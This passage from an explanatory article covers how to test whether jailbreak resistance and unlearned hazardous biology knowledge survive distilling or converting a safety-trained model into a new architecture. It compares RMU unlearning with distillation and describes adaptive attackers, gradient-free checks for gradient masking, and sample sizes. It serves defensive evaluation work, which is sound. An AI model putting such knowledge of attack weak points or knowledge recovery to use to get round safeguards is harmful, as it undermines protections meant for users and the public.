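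Whether the resistance survives depends on whether the new model starts from newly initialised weights, because a conversion that copies the predecessor's feed-forward layers also copies any suppressed knowledge in them. It also depends on the training data, because a teacher that still answers some harmful requests can pass on harmful knowledge through those answers. Leaving a subject out of the training data may not be enough. In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student learned to recognise handwritten threes without seeing one in training, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits carried information about threes.

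In a related experiment, *Can Native Safety Travel?* used an existing model as the student instead of a fresh one. The teacher, from a project called Deep Ignorance, never learned certain hazardous biology because its developers had filtered it out of the pretraining data. The student, Zephyr-7B-beta, had already learned it. The paper compared distillation with RMU, a standard unlearning method, by testing the resulting models on hazardous biology questions before and after fine-tuning on school maths. Lower accuracy means more thorough forgetting.

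| Model | Biology accuracy before | Biology accuracy after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher that never learned the subject | 24.63% | 25.19% | 42.19% |
| Zephyr after RMU | 28.07% | 36.25% | 56.94% |
| Zephyr distilled from the teacher | 31.32% | 31.97% | 51.43% |

RMU removed more of the biology knowledge at first, but over eight points came back after unrelated fine-tuning on maths. The distilled student forgot less and lost more general ability, but its forgetting was much more stable. The fine-tuning did not try to reteach the biology, which would have been a much harder test.

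No jailbreak, present or future, can elicit an ability that a model lacks. But this protection covers only knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. A model that can write persuasive letters can also write a persuasive scam, and removing one ability would damage the other. A converted successor would still need to refuse requests for scams.

### What a convincing test needs

To know whether resistance survived, a developer has to compare the successor's attack success rate with those of other models tested in the same way.

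| Model to test | What the comparison with the successor shows |
|---|---|
| Hardened original | How much resistance the conversion lost |
| Hardened original after the same final fine-tuning | How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning and how much from the new architecture |
| Same student trained without the hardened teacher | How much resistance the teacher passed on |
| Same student hardened directly | Whether passing resistance on is better than starting again |

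Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the second comparison to measure general ability, giving the original transformer the same final training as the hybrid. In the third, if the successor copies weights from the hardened model, those weights carry some of the hardening even if the developer skips the matching step. The control should therefore be the original model from before hardening, converted in the same way. If the student starts from scratch, the control can be the same student given only ordinary training on the same data.

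Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of harmful requests against the hardened original, 40% against its successor, and 80% against a successor built without the hardened teacher. The conversion has preserved 57% of the difference, since (80 − 40)/(80 − 10) = 0.57. If directly hardening the model built without that teacher lowers its rate to 15%, the inherited resistance is real but not a substitute for direct hardening. It could still be useful if it reduced the training that direct hardening requires, which the developer could check by also hardening the first successor and recording how much training it took.

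The attacks have to adapt to each model. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), which tests a jailbreak detector for a small Mamba model, warns that results against fixed attacks do not guarantee robustness to adaptive ones. Testing a conversion therefore means training a new attacker against each model in the table, with the same number of attempts for each, as Shah and colleagues did for consistency training. An attacker trained only on the original would make a successor look more robust than it is if its weak points had moved. Running the original's known jailbreaks on the successor as well would show whether the old weak points remain.

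Results from gradient-based attacks need to be checked with a gradient-free attack. A state-space layer computes its output through a long chain of updates, and an attack written for transformers may fail on it for numerical reasons, much as the first attacks on defensive distillation did. Bosco and Srinivasan attacked their Mamba model both with gradients passed through these updates and with a gradient-free version. If the gradient-free attack succeeds where the gradient-based one fails, the apparent resistance probably comes from gradient masking.

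*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) applied three attacks to seven safety-trained models and found that the same attack could produce very different results depending on the model's operational state, such as what context it already had. The developer should therefore repeat the tests with earlier conversation in the prompt and, because the converted model has a fixed-size state, with long documents. The tests should also include harmless requests, to detect over-refusal, and a further round of ordinary fine-tuning, which revealed the differences in *Can Native Safety Travel?*.

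Finally, the test needs enough requests. JailbreakBench, a common benchmark, has 100. With independent samples of that size, a developer could easily mistake a real difference between 10% and 15% for noise. By the usual formula, detecting that difference four times out of five at the 5% significance level takes about 680 requests per model. Testing every model on the same requests can reduce that number, because the developer can then compare the models request by request.
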